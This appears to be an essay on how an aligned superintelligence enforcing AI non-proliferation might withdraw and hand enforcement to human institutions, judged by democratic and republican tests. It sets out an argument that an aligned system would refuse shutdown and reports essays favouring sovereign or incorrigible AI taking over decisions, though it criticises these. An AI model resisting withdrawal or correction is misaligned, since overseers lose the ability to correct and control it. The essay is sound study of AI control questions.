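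| Test | Question | Existing example | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Falls short; technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Unsolved; technical progress might help |
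| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its decisions? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

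Existing institutions have a mixed record on accountability. Central banks do well, partly because they publish minutes and legislators have their own economists. The Roman dictator Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days, well within the six-month limit, but Rost notes that emergency powers in the twentieth century tended to expand and persist. In 2012 twelve national parliaments formally objected to a proposed EU law on collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal but cited a lack of support from governments, so the parliaments' power to object may have made little difference.

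In ordinary institutions, one check can make up for the weakness of another. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question and replace its leaders. Rost argues that this isn't possible with a superintelligence, because legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all require overseers who can judge its work. If they can't, the institution fails all three tests. Better tools might reveal the system's reasoning, but people might still be unable to follow it.

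Rost treats failure on any one of the six tests as disqualifying, but concedes that existing institutions do not satisfy all of them perfectly. Rost answers the objection that democratic standards were bound to condemn a superintelligence by arguing that a rigged framework would have failed every existing institution too. This is only partly convincing, because the varied results show that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any system far more capable than people could pass.

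### How a human enforcement body would do

Rost does not apply the tests to a human body that enforces AI non-proliferation, so the judgments below are not Rost's. They use the draft by Scher and colleagues as the example.

The body starts with a large advantage in legitimacy because its officials can give reasons that other people understand. It could lose this advantage by relying on sealed devices. In the Wisconsin case, the developer kept the algorithm's workings secret, and the state's Supreme Court let judges consult the scores only with warnings about the algorithm's limits. An official who closed a data centre because an unexplained device had raised an alarm would find that decision harder to justify than those judges would find theirs. Open designs would largely solve the problem.

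Some secrecy about dangerous methods is unavoidable, so the enforcement body would need to be especially easy to question and penalise. Only the American and Chinese governments could do both. The body would therefore fail the non-domination test for most of the world, although the two leading states would restrain each other. A conference with real votes and an outside tribunal would make the body easier to question and penalise.

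The enforcement body should be highly corrigible as long as it has no armed forces, because governments could cut its budget or dismiss its director and its staff could do little to resist. The staff could resist if they alone controlled the codes that keep chips running, so governments should hold those codes themselves.

The subsidiarity test is harder to pass. National agencies would punish most offenders, and small training runs would need no approval. But the body's authority would expand as training needed less compute, even if nobody in it wanted more power. Each extension of that authority should therefore expire after a few years unless members renew it, and the body should have to show that a narrower rule would not work.

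As for resilience, the separate American and Chinese verification efforts provide useful duplication, but a quarrel between two governments can paralyse the council.

The human enforcement body therefore has serious faults under this draft, but institutional designers already know how to reduce most of them, so it is a better candidate than the superintelligence on these tests. It would lose much of that advantage if it came to depend on AI assistants whose advice nobody could judge.

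### Capture by a faction

Good rules may fail if a faction takes over the body that enforces them. This danger is unusually large after a handover, because the body might inherit monitoring tools far better than anyone else's. The faction could then switch off an opponent's data centres, spy on critics, or secretly build a superintelligence while preventing everyone else from doing so.

The best protection is to give the enforcement body tools that are less useful for seizing power. A device that can send out only hashes of a data centre's traffic, for example, does not let its operator read people's messages. Before leaving, the superintelligence could build in many such limits without slowing enforcement.

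Some powers will remain dangerous, such as issuing permission codes or opening an archive of forbidden methods. Engineers can help guard against their misuse by splitting a cryptographic key among several holders, so that a set number of them must cooperate to use it. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of falling under a faction's control and, separately, a 10% chance of being unavailable or refusing to act when needed.

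| Keys required | Chance that a faction controls enough | Chance that too few holders act |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 10% | 10% |
| Both of two | 1% | 19% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five keys does better on each measure than requiring both of two, which is another argument against leaving everything to two governments. But the calculation assumes the holders are independent, and three close allies might fall to the same faction or vote together. The United States and China would also be reluctant to let three other governments shut down their data centres. They might accept three of five for short pauses but insist on more keys for anything permanent.

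Scher and colleagues mention a stronger device, a switch that would let each of the two governments permanently disable the other's clusters, but leave it out of their draft. Such a switch would deter a government from leaving the treaty. But a faction that seized either government could use it to destroy much of the other country's computing capacity, so a switch that only pauses the chips would be safer.

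Having separate inspectorates reduces the risk that captured inspectors will ignore a project. If three inspectorates each had an independent 10% chance of finding a project in a given month, there would be a 27% chance that at least one would find it. But if each wrongly flagged 5% of innocent sites, together they would flag about 14%. More people would also learn dangerous methods. Two or three inspectorates may be enough, if they have separate budgets and leaders and any of them can order a short pause.

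Public reporting is slower and would not stop a sudden seizure of power. It is more useful against gradual capture, such as when inspectors hope for jobs at the companies they inspect. Rost, citing the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's work on institutional decay, notes that such decline is hard to detect from inside an institution. The body could publish how many inspections, pauses and exemptions each country received and how often the tribunal overturned the body's orders. Outsiders could then see whether it was treating some countries more gently. The draft already requires a public statement of the purpose, targets and stopping conditions for each use of force, although a government may delay the statement for security reasons.

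### Whether a superintelligence would be more impartial

These safeguards are necessary because human officials have careers, home countries and friends. An aligned superintelligence would need no salary and would have no family to threaten. It could apply the same standard to every data centre, and governments could have examined its training for hidden loyalties before giving it the job. It could act within seconds, avoiding most of the trade-off between checks and speed. If the results of enforcement were all that mattered, this would be a strong case for keeping the superintelligence as the enforcer.

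Rost calls the argument from results the strongest defence of AI government and says that nobody should dismiss it. But people need some way to tell whether the results are good. Comparing how often the system acted against each country would not be enough, because they would also have to know how often each country had cheated, and the system might be the only source of that information. It might also understand better than anyone which measures of success were misleading, so people would be relying on it to assess itself.

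A truly aligned superintelligence would probably be more impartial than any council of governments, but an impartial enforcer can still be wrong, and those affected need a way to challenge it. Human officials are more biased, but their biases often conflict. American and Chinese inspectors, for example, each have every reason to expose the other country's violations. This arrangement can work without anyone being impartial, provided the two sides do not collude. A single superintelligence would have no rival to expose its mistakes, so an error in its idea of fairness would affect every case.

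Whether to hand enforcement to humans depends on how confident people are in the superintelligence's alignment and how bad they expect human enforcement to be. If human governments would almost certainly fail to stop a rival AI, keeping the superintelligence as an impartial enforcer might be worth the loss of freedom. If governments could do the job reasonably well, some bias would be acceptable in exchange for being able to correct the enforcers.

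### What exists in December 2026

Present institutions are far from any of these designs. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The vice president presented it as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's new AI task force told companies in October to report incidents.

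The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced deadlines for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
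- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, each will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to monitor the alignment of models in critical areas and keep them from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

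These are useful first steps, because an enforcement body would need experienced auditors and companies used to dealing with them. But each company hires its own auditor, and a committee of its own board reviews whether it has kept its promises. As Stan points out, the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. The commitments also cover only six American companies, so they give the United States and China no way to check each other's work.

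The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force. That may make sense while the work is voluntary and mostly about security. Under a treaty, American intelligence agencies would supply much of the evidence against suspected violators, so the official who oversees those agencies should not also decide whether they used their powers properly.

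## How the superintelligence withdraws and whether it can return

Even a well-designed enforcement body would be subordinate to a superintelligence that could overrule it. How much power the superintelligence gives up depends on how it withdraws. People could delete it, or switch it off and keep a copy they can restart. It could stay dormant and reactivate itself if a rival appeared. It could also keep guarding against rivals until a fixed date and then stop, or keep running but only give advice.

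| Form | Who can restart it | Does it still watch? | Could people refuse its return? | If the human body fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nobody, if every copy is gone | No | There is nothing to refuse | People face the rival alone |
| Dormancy with a human restart | The people who hold the keys | No | Yes, if enough keyholders say no | The keyholders can wake it, if they agree in time |
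| Dormancy with a self-triggered return | The system itself | Yes, at least through sensors | No | It returns and stops the rival |
| Expiry date | Nobody, unless somebody can extend the date | Until the date | Only by refusing an extension | It steps in before the date; afterwards people are alone |
| Advice only | It never stops, but its operators can switch it off | Only what people show it | Yes, by ignoring it | It can warn people, but they have to act |

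Letting people restart the superintelligence looks like a good compromise, but it would work better against open violations than secret ones. The keyholders would know at once if a nuclear-armed government expelled the inspectors and put all its data centres to work, but they might find out too late that a secret project had succeeded. The switched-off copy would also have stopped improving when it was shut down, and somebody would have to keep a large data centre ready to run it.

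A self-triggered return avoids the delay, but the system would have to stop people from disabling it, or a violator would disable it first. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on whether democracy could survive an aligned superintelligence, argues that a system that reliably protects democracy must be incorrigible on that point, meaning that nobody can correct it. People therefore could not fix a mistake in its design. One reader suggested having a corrigible AI build the incorrigible one. Someone replied that this only moves the problem to the first AI, which people would also have to trust.

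An expiry date on the superintelligence's enforcement role lets everyone plan ahead, including violators, who could prepare in secret and start the day after. Any date is a guess about when people will be ready, as Goertzel more or less admitted about the 200-year limit he proposed for his AI Nanny. Whoever can extend the date decides how long the superintelligence keeps the role, so the superintelligence itself must not be able to extend it.

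Pettit counts misrepresenting someone's options as interference, so a superintelligence that only gave advice would still have power over people if it could mislead them without their noticing, even if it never lied. A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* expects that a superintelligence could get whatever political outcome it wanted by manipulating public opinion, without breaking any law. A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* pointed out that people can wipe an AI inspector's memory but not a human inspector's, which suggests a partial remedy. Operators could ask the adviser a question, keep the answer and restore the system to its earlier state, so that it could not pursue a plan from one conversation to the next. But they would still be running a superintelligence, and somebody might seize it.

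### What deletion leaves behind

Even after the system was deleted, someone might be able to use surviving copies of its weights, its developers' methods or its own discoveries to build a rival faster than they could from public research.

The weights are the most dangerous of these, because a thief would not have to train anything. The breakout time could shrink from years to the time it takes to copy the weights and run them. The thief could then run more copies side by side, or retrain one for other purposes.

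Nobody can prove that no copy of the superintelligence remains. The best evidence would be a complete history of where the system had been. If it had only run in a few guarded data centres, and recorders showed that nothing the size of its weights had left, inspectors could destroy the storage devices and be fairly confident that no copy survived. An aligned system could help by staying in those data centres from the start. A dishonest one might have hidden a copy long before the inspection, and human auditors would be unlikely to find it.

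Methods are harder to destroy because people remember them. If the system's methods reduced the compute needed to train a rival from 10^26 to 10^23 FLOP, sixteen undeclared H100s could complete the training run in about six months. What the developers knew before they built the system will survive in their memories and files, so the enforcement body would have to treat them much as governments treat nuclear weapon designers. The system's own later discoveries are easier to contain because it need never reveal them. But keeping them secret conflicts with the staff's need to understand the tools it leaves them, so the system should base those tools on ordinary engineering wherever it can, even if they work less well.

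Restarting the superintelligence would require keeping its weights, which could be stolen. If there were a 1% chance each year that somebody stole or leaked them, the chance would be about 10% over ten years and 39% over fifty. The keepers could lower the risk by encrypting the weights, storing them offline and splitting the key among several governments. They could also keep the weights only for the enforcement body's first decade, when it is least experienced, and then destroy them.

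A faction that wanted a superintelligence could use the restart procedure to get one, by faking evidence of a rival and persuading the keyholders to act. If the system obeyed whoever woke it, the faction would gain far more than it could by building its own. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* also warns that the wrong people could seize an obedient AI, and for that reason argues that governments should quickly replace theirs with a sovereign one, "before some sociopath(s) gets ahold of the reins of power".

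### Whether a sleeping protector dominates

A superintelligence kept in reserve might not interfere in anything for decades. Pettit and Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, disagree on a version of the question of whether people would be free during that time. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny argues that people object to masters and despots because of inferiority, which means being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy.

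In *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, Icardi (2025) objects that the republican view is "possibilist", because it counts a person as dominated if someone else could interfere, even if everybody knows they never will. He also objects that, on this view, any kind of will can dominate, including that of a group or a state. Together, he argues, these features make domination inescapable, since some people could always join forces against you.

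Kolodny and republicans disagree about an example from the philosopher Matthew Kramer. In it, a gentle giant is strong enough to do whatever he likes to a community, but he has no wish to use that strength, so he goes to live alone on a nearby hill. Kolodny thinks the villagers are not the giant's inferiors. Republicans generally say that he dominates them, because he can change his mind whenever he likes. A superintelligence that sleeps but can wake itself is in nearly the same position as the giant.

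Pettit replies that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* an existing agent to interfere with you, with the power it has now, or it may be possible *that* some agent will come to have such power. Only the first is domination, however unlikely the agent is to act. The second is a risk, which deserves worry in proportion to its probability. Strangers who might one day combine against you pose only this kind of risk, so domination is not inescapable. Pettit adds that agents must know about their power to have it in the full sense.

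Pettit is not writing about AI, but the distinction separates the two kinds of dormancy. A system that monitors the world and decides when to return has power now, so it dominates. A switched-off system cannot observe or act. It may regain power, but it dominates nobody until somebody restarts it.

The keyholders know they can restart the system, and if it would obey them once running, they could interfere with anyone on Earth. Human control of the restart therefore matters mainly because it moves the domination from the machine to the keyholders. That is still an improvement, because other people can question, outvote and replace them.

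A tripwire is a harder case because nobody's will decides when the system wakes. A simple program would wake it whenever sensors detected a forbidden training run. Pettit calls agents of this limited sort "plan-taking". They have ready responses to a few situations, like lifesavers on a beach, whereas a "plan-making" agent can work out what to do in any situation. The tripwire is plan-taking, but it would wake a plan-making superintelligence that nobody could hold to its instructions. People would probably not be dominated while the superintelligence slept, but they would be from the moment it woke, and they would have no way to put it back to sleep.

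Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, holds that one party can be another's inferior only if both are natural individuals. If so, a superintelligence, asleep or awake, could apparently not make anybody its inferior. That is hard to accept because, on Kolodny's account as Pettit reports it, someone can become subordinate just by fearing a stronger party's power or feeling grateful that it goes unused. Governments living alongside a superintelligence that can wake itself would surely feel both fear and gratitude, and would check every ambitious project against what might disturb it. Part of Kolodny's reason for the restriction is that ranking a person against a collective body is a category mistake, but a single artificial mind that talks and gives reasons is not obviously like a collective body.

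Kolodny's theory does apply to the keyholders, because they are people. He does not object to every inequality of power, and thinks one is less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope or easy to escape. The power to restart a superintelligence would be used rarely, if ever, but nobody could escape it. So the keyholders would need to meet his further conditions for officials. They would have to act only for impersonal reasons, be subject to their own decisions, answer to everyone else, and give everyone an equal opportunity to influence what they do.

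A narrower republican theory reaches the same conclusion. Gädeke (2019) denies that the capacity to interfere is enough for domination. As Icardi explains, a mugger who catches you alone has only opportunistic power, whereas domination requires power rooted in the structure of society. A thief who ran a stolen copy of the weights would resemble the mugger, at least at first, but keyholders appointed by treaty would have structural power if anyone does. Kolodny replies that Gädeke's theory is really about hierarchy, but the keyholders' power would be objectionable under either description.

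Another exchange between Kolodny and Pettit bears on how to write the rules for a restart. Kolodny argues that if the people can check the state, they can also harm anyone they like by lifting the check. Pettit answers that people can have a joint plan to check the state without having one to stop, just as drivers can all follow the rules of the road without a shared plan to abandon them. The keyholders could not use this defence, because a restart procedure is already a plan for releasing the power they are meant to contain.

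The procedure should therefore allow a restart only in a few listed emergencies, against a named project, and for a few weeks at most. A good standard for it is Pettit's "tough-luck test", which says that people who lose from a decision should have good reason to think they were just unlucky, and that the authorities would have decided the same way without any ill will towards them. If the system shuts down a country's data centres, that country should be able to see that any other country would have been treated the same way.

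Republicans could support keeping a restart option instead of deletion, even though someone would be in charge of it. *Preserving Republican Freedom*, an earlier defence of Pettit's theory, argues that institutions should maximise the non-domination that people can expect, and a rival superintelligence would dominate everyone. If the enforcement body had a 1% chance each year of letting a rival through, and a restart would stop six in ten such rivals, the option would remove 0.6 percentage points of risk a year. It would be worth keeping only if theft, misuse and false alarms together added less risk than that.

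### Why an aligned system might refuse to go

All of this assumes that the superintelligence agrees to withdraw. There is a simple argument that an aligned one would refuse:

1. An aligned system does what is best for people.
2. It can prevent a rival more reliably than any human institution.
3. If prevention fails, people may lose everything, with no second chance.
4. So it is better for people if the system stays.
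5. So an aligned system will stay, whatever people ask of it.

A refusal to withdraw would be alarming whatever its motive, because outsiders could not tell a system that kept its role out of kindness from one that had taken over. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* lists resisting correction or shutdown among the behaviours that, taken to the limit, amount to losing control of AI.

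The first premise is the weak point, because serving people's welfare is different from obeying their decision. A system that serves their welfare works out whether they will be better off without it, while an obedient one leaves when told to. A surgeon may be right that a patient needs an operation, but if the patient refuses, the surgeon can only try to persuade them. An obedient system could likewise warn people that they were making a terrible mistake and then shut itself down. Keep the Future Human, an online essay about AGI and superintelligence, makes a similar distinction between obedient and sovereign AI, and describes obedient systems as likely to be more predictable. That predictability would be a considerable advantage when the system has to withdraw.

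A system that served people's welfare might also agree to withdraw if it considered self-government a large part of that welfare. But people would then be relying on the weight it gave self-government, which they could not check.

Given this distinction, the argument does not hold for every aligned system, but three difficulties remain. One is that developers have to choose obedience before they build the system. If they build a system that serves people's welfare and later ask it to become obedient, it may refuse for the same reason it refuses to leave.

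An obedient system also needs a way to determine whose decision counts. A government that had just seized power might order it to withdraw so that nobody would stop the government's own AI project. If the system could ignore orders it thought illegitimate, it would again be relying on its own judgement. A mechanical rule, such as requiring a fixed number of keys or votes, leaves much less to that judgement, although the rule can give the wrong result.

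People would base their decision largely on the system's own forecasts. If it told them honestly that the chance of catastrophe without it was 40%, most would probably beg it to stay. They would need their own evidence about how well their institutions worked.

Even if the system will obey an order to withdraw, giving that order may be unwise. The argument that the system should refuse to leave then becomes an argument that people should not send it away, and they have to answer it on its merits.

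### The case for keeping it on guard

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) makes an unusually bold version of this case. Its pseudonymous author, a guest writer for the research group Forethought, wants AIs to take over most high-stakes decisions once there is strong evidence that they are aligned. It argues that evolution did not shape humans to be good, but developers can try to make an AI as honest and compassionate as they like. It also argues that a superintelligence would answer hard factual questions better than humans and could decide faster than any human when technology was changing quickly.

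The essay also replies to the complaint that this would disenfranchise people. Voters already hand most decisions to representatives, few people object to children being unable to vote, and nobody thinks people who know nothing about cancer should vote on which treatments to develop. Bentham's Bulldog finds it plausible that democratic participation matters only because of the decisions it leads to. Humans could also keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. And if conscious digital minds come to outnumber people enormously, leaving humans in charge may disenfranchise far more beings than it protects.

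Much of this applies more strongly to a superintelligence that only guards against rivals, because people would still run their schools, courts and economies. They would lose only the freedom to build a superintelligence, which a human enforcement body would also deny them. A 1% yearly risk of a rival under human enforcement adds up to about 40% over fifty years, whereas a superintelligence that cut the yearly risk to 0.01% would reduce the total to about 0.5%. Someone who thought a rival might kill everyone would have to value republican freedom very highly to accept the 40% risk.

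Sending the system away also protects people less than it seems to. A badly misaligned system would only pretend to leave, so one that really leaves was at least fairly well aligned. Its departure removes the risk of slower errors, such as a slightly wrong idea of human interests or a change of values as the system improves itself.

A commenter on *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* goes further and doubts that a benevolent superintelligence would need rules at all. The commenter argues that people bind governments with rules mainly because they do not fully trust them, and that fixed rules sometimes give results everyone regrets. On this view, it would be better to let the superintelligence do what is best in each case.

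The weakness of the case is that people would have to be right about the system the first time. The conditions that Bentham's Bulldog sets, including evidence of alignment, good performance on smaller decisions and a willingness to revise values, all apply before AIs take power. If the evidence were misleading, those conditions would give people no way to take the power back. Errors that build up slowly over centuries are also the ones that people living under the system would be least likely to notice. A human institution will make more mistakes, but its successors can correct many of them.

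The result also depends heavily on how well humans do the job. A yearly risk of 0.1% adds up to only about 5% over fifty years. The guard would still be safer, but many people might accept that much extra risk in order to govern themselves. If the yearly risk is 1%, the case for keeping the guard is very strong.

### Bargaining over the exit

Even if people want the superintelligence to leave, their governments have to agree on what replaces it. The terms will depend on each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, as a commenter on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* called it. Today, the last resort is war. If a superintelligence prevents war, governments will negotiate every deal with a different last resort in mind.

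Under the night-watchman's retirement clause, the night-watchman stays if talks on its exit fail, and this default can skew the deal or prevent one. Suppose an orderly exit is worth 100 points to two powers together, and they share equally whatever a deal adds to what each would get without one. If each would get 30 points without a deal, they divide the 100 points evenly. Now suppose instead that failed talks leave the night-watchman in place, which is worth 60 points to the first power and 20 to the second. The deal then gives the first power 70 points and the second 30. If staying were worth 70 and 40 points, no deal could satisfy both powers, because together they would need more than 100 points, and the night-watchman would never leave.

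The commenter thought the fallback on Earth could reasonably be existing property rights without war. Choosing a fallback is harder for resources that nobody owns yet, such as those in space, because there is no status quo to return to. A power that expected to do badly under a proposed fallback might refuse to let anyone create the guard. Governments might then have to start by settling questions they had hoped to postpone.

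A guard that stopped only rival superintelligences would leave governments able to go to war as a last resort, but the talks about its exit would still need a rule for what happens if they fail. If the guard stayed until governments agreed, those that did best under it could block an agreement indefinitely. If it left on a fixed date even without an agreement, the country with the most chips could stall until then and start an AI race that it expected to win.

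A better fallback would be a complete human institution, written into the original agreement, that took over automatically if governments could not agree on another. Stalling would then help only those who preferred the default institution to anything they could negotiate. Governments would probably find it easiest to agree on the default before the guard exists, when none of them can be sure who will be strong when it withdraws. The superintelligence could answer questions about the options, but it should not choose the default, because that would let it decide who benefited from its departure.

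### A staged handover

Bentham's Bulldog proposes testing AIs on low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, before trusting them with larger ones, and having a period in which people make the most important decisions in consultation with AI. The same caution makes sense when a superintelligence hands authority to human institutions. The five stages below are illustrative and don't come from a published plan, and their durations are rough guesses.

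1. **Shadow operation, two years.** The enforcement body receives the same data as the superintelligence and decides what it would do, but the superintelligence still does the enforcing. Before each decision, both sides publish a hash of their answer so that neither can change it afterwards.
2. **Human operation with a backstop, about five years.** The body's orders take effect. The superintelligence steps in only if a real project is about to succeed, and each time it does so counts as a failure for the body.
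3. **Silence, three years.** The superintelligence gives no more advice or warnings, though it would still act at the last moment.
4. **Dormancy, ten years.** People switch the system off, and keyholders from several countries control the restart.
5. **Deletion.** Inspectors destroy the weights, unless a large majority of members votes to keep them for another fixed period.

Real violations would be too rare to show whether the body was any good, so it would need drills. A separate team would set up projects that looked forbidden but ran harmless calculations, with real chips, electricity bills and attempts at concealment. The body's staff would not know when or where a drill would happen. A hidden cluster's 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, but the team could reuse them.

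| Drill | What a real violator would need | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden run on 10,000 declared chips | 3 days for 10^24 FLOP | Chips off within 24 hours |
| Hidden cluster of 1,000 chips | Nearly 8 years for 10^26 FLOP, or less with better methods | Found and shut down within a year |
| Innocent site that looks suspicious | Nothing, since there is no violation | At most a pause, which ends within two weeks |
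| Faked evidence of a rival | Enough keyholders who believe it | The keyholders refuse to restart the system |

Finding 90% of hidden clusters within a year is a demanding target. Inspectors would need about a 17% chance of detecting each cluster in any given month.

Passing a few drills would be weak evidence that an inspection body is reliable. A body that misses one project in ten would still pass 29 drills in a row about 5% of the time, so 29 straight passes would be fairly good evidence that its true miss rate was lower than that. But a body that misses only one project in fifty would fail this test 44% of the time. If the test allowed one miss in 46 drills, the weaker body would still pass only about 5% of the time, while the better one would pass 77% of the time. At ten drills a year, 46 drills would take between four and five years, which is why the second stage has to be so long.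 Equally strong evidence that the miss rate was below 1% would take 299 drills without a miss.

The superintelligence could design much better disguises than any human team, so it should probably set some of the drills. But it should not set all of them or mark the results, because that would let it decide whether it withdraws. Governments should fix the pass marks before the first stage begins, when nobody yet knows how well the body will do.

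Drills cannot fully test the enforcement body before the superintelligence withdraws. Few governments will seriously try to cheat while the superintelligence is on guard, so the body will face its most capable opponents only after the withdrawal. Drills also cannot show whether a president would really cut off trade with a nuclear-armed power, because the leaders would have to know that it was an exercise. Otherwise, the drill could start a real crisis.

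The hardest choice is what to do if the human enforcement body keeps failing its tests. If it must pass before the superintelligence leaves, a government that wants the superintelligence to stay can keep it in place indefinitely by underfunding the inspectors. If the handover goes ahead on schedule, people may lose the superintelligence's protection when they are plainly not ready to take over. One compromise is to repeat a failed stage once automatically, then require a two-thirds vote of the members for each further repeat. The failures would be public, so members who voted to go ahead would at least know roughly how much risk they were taking.
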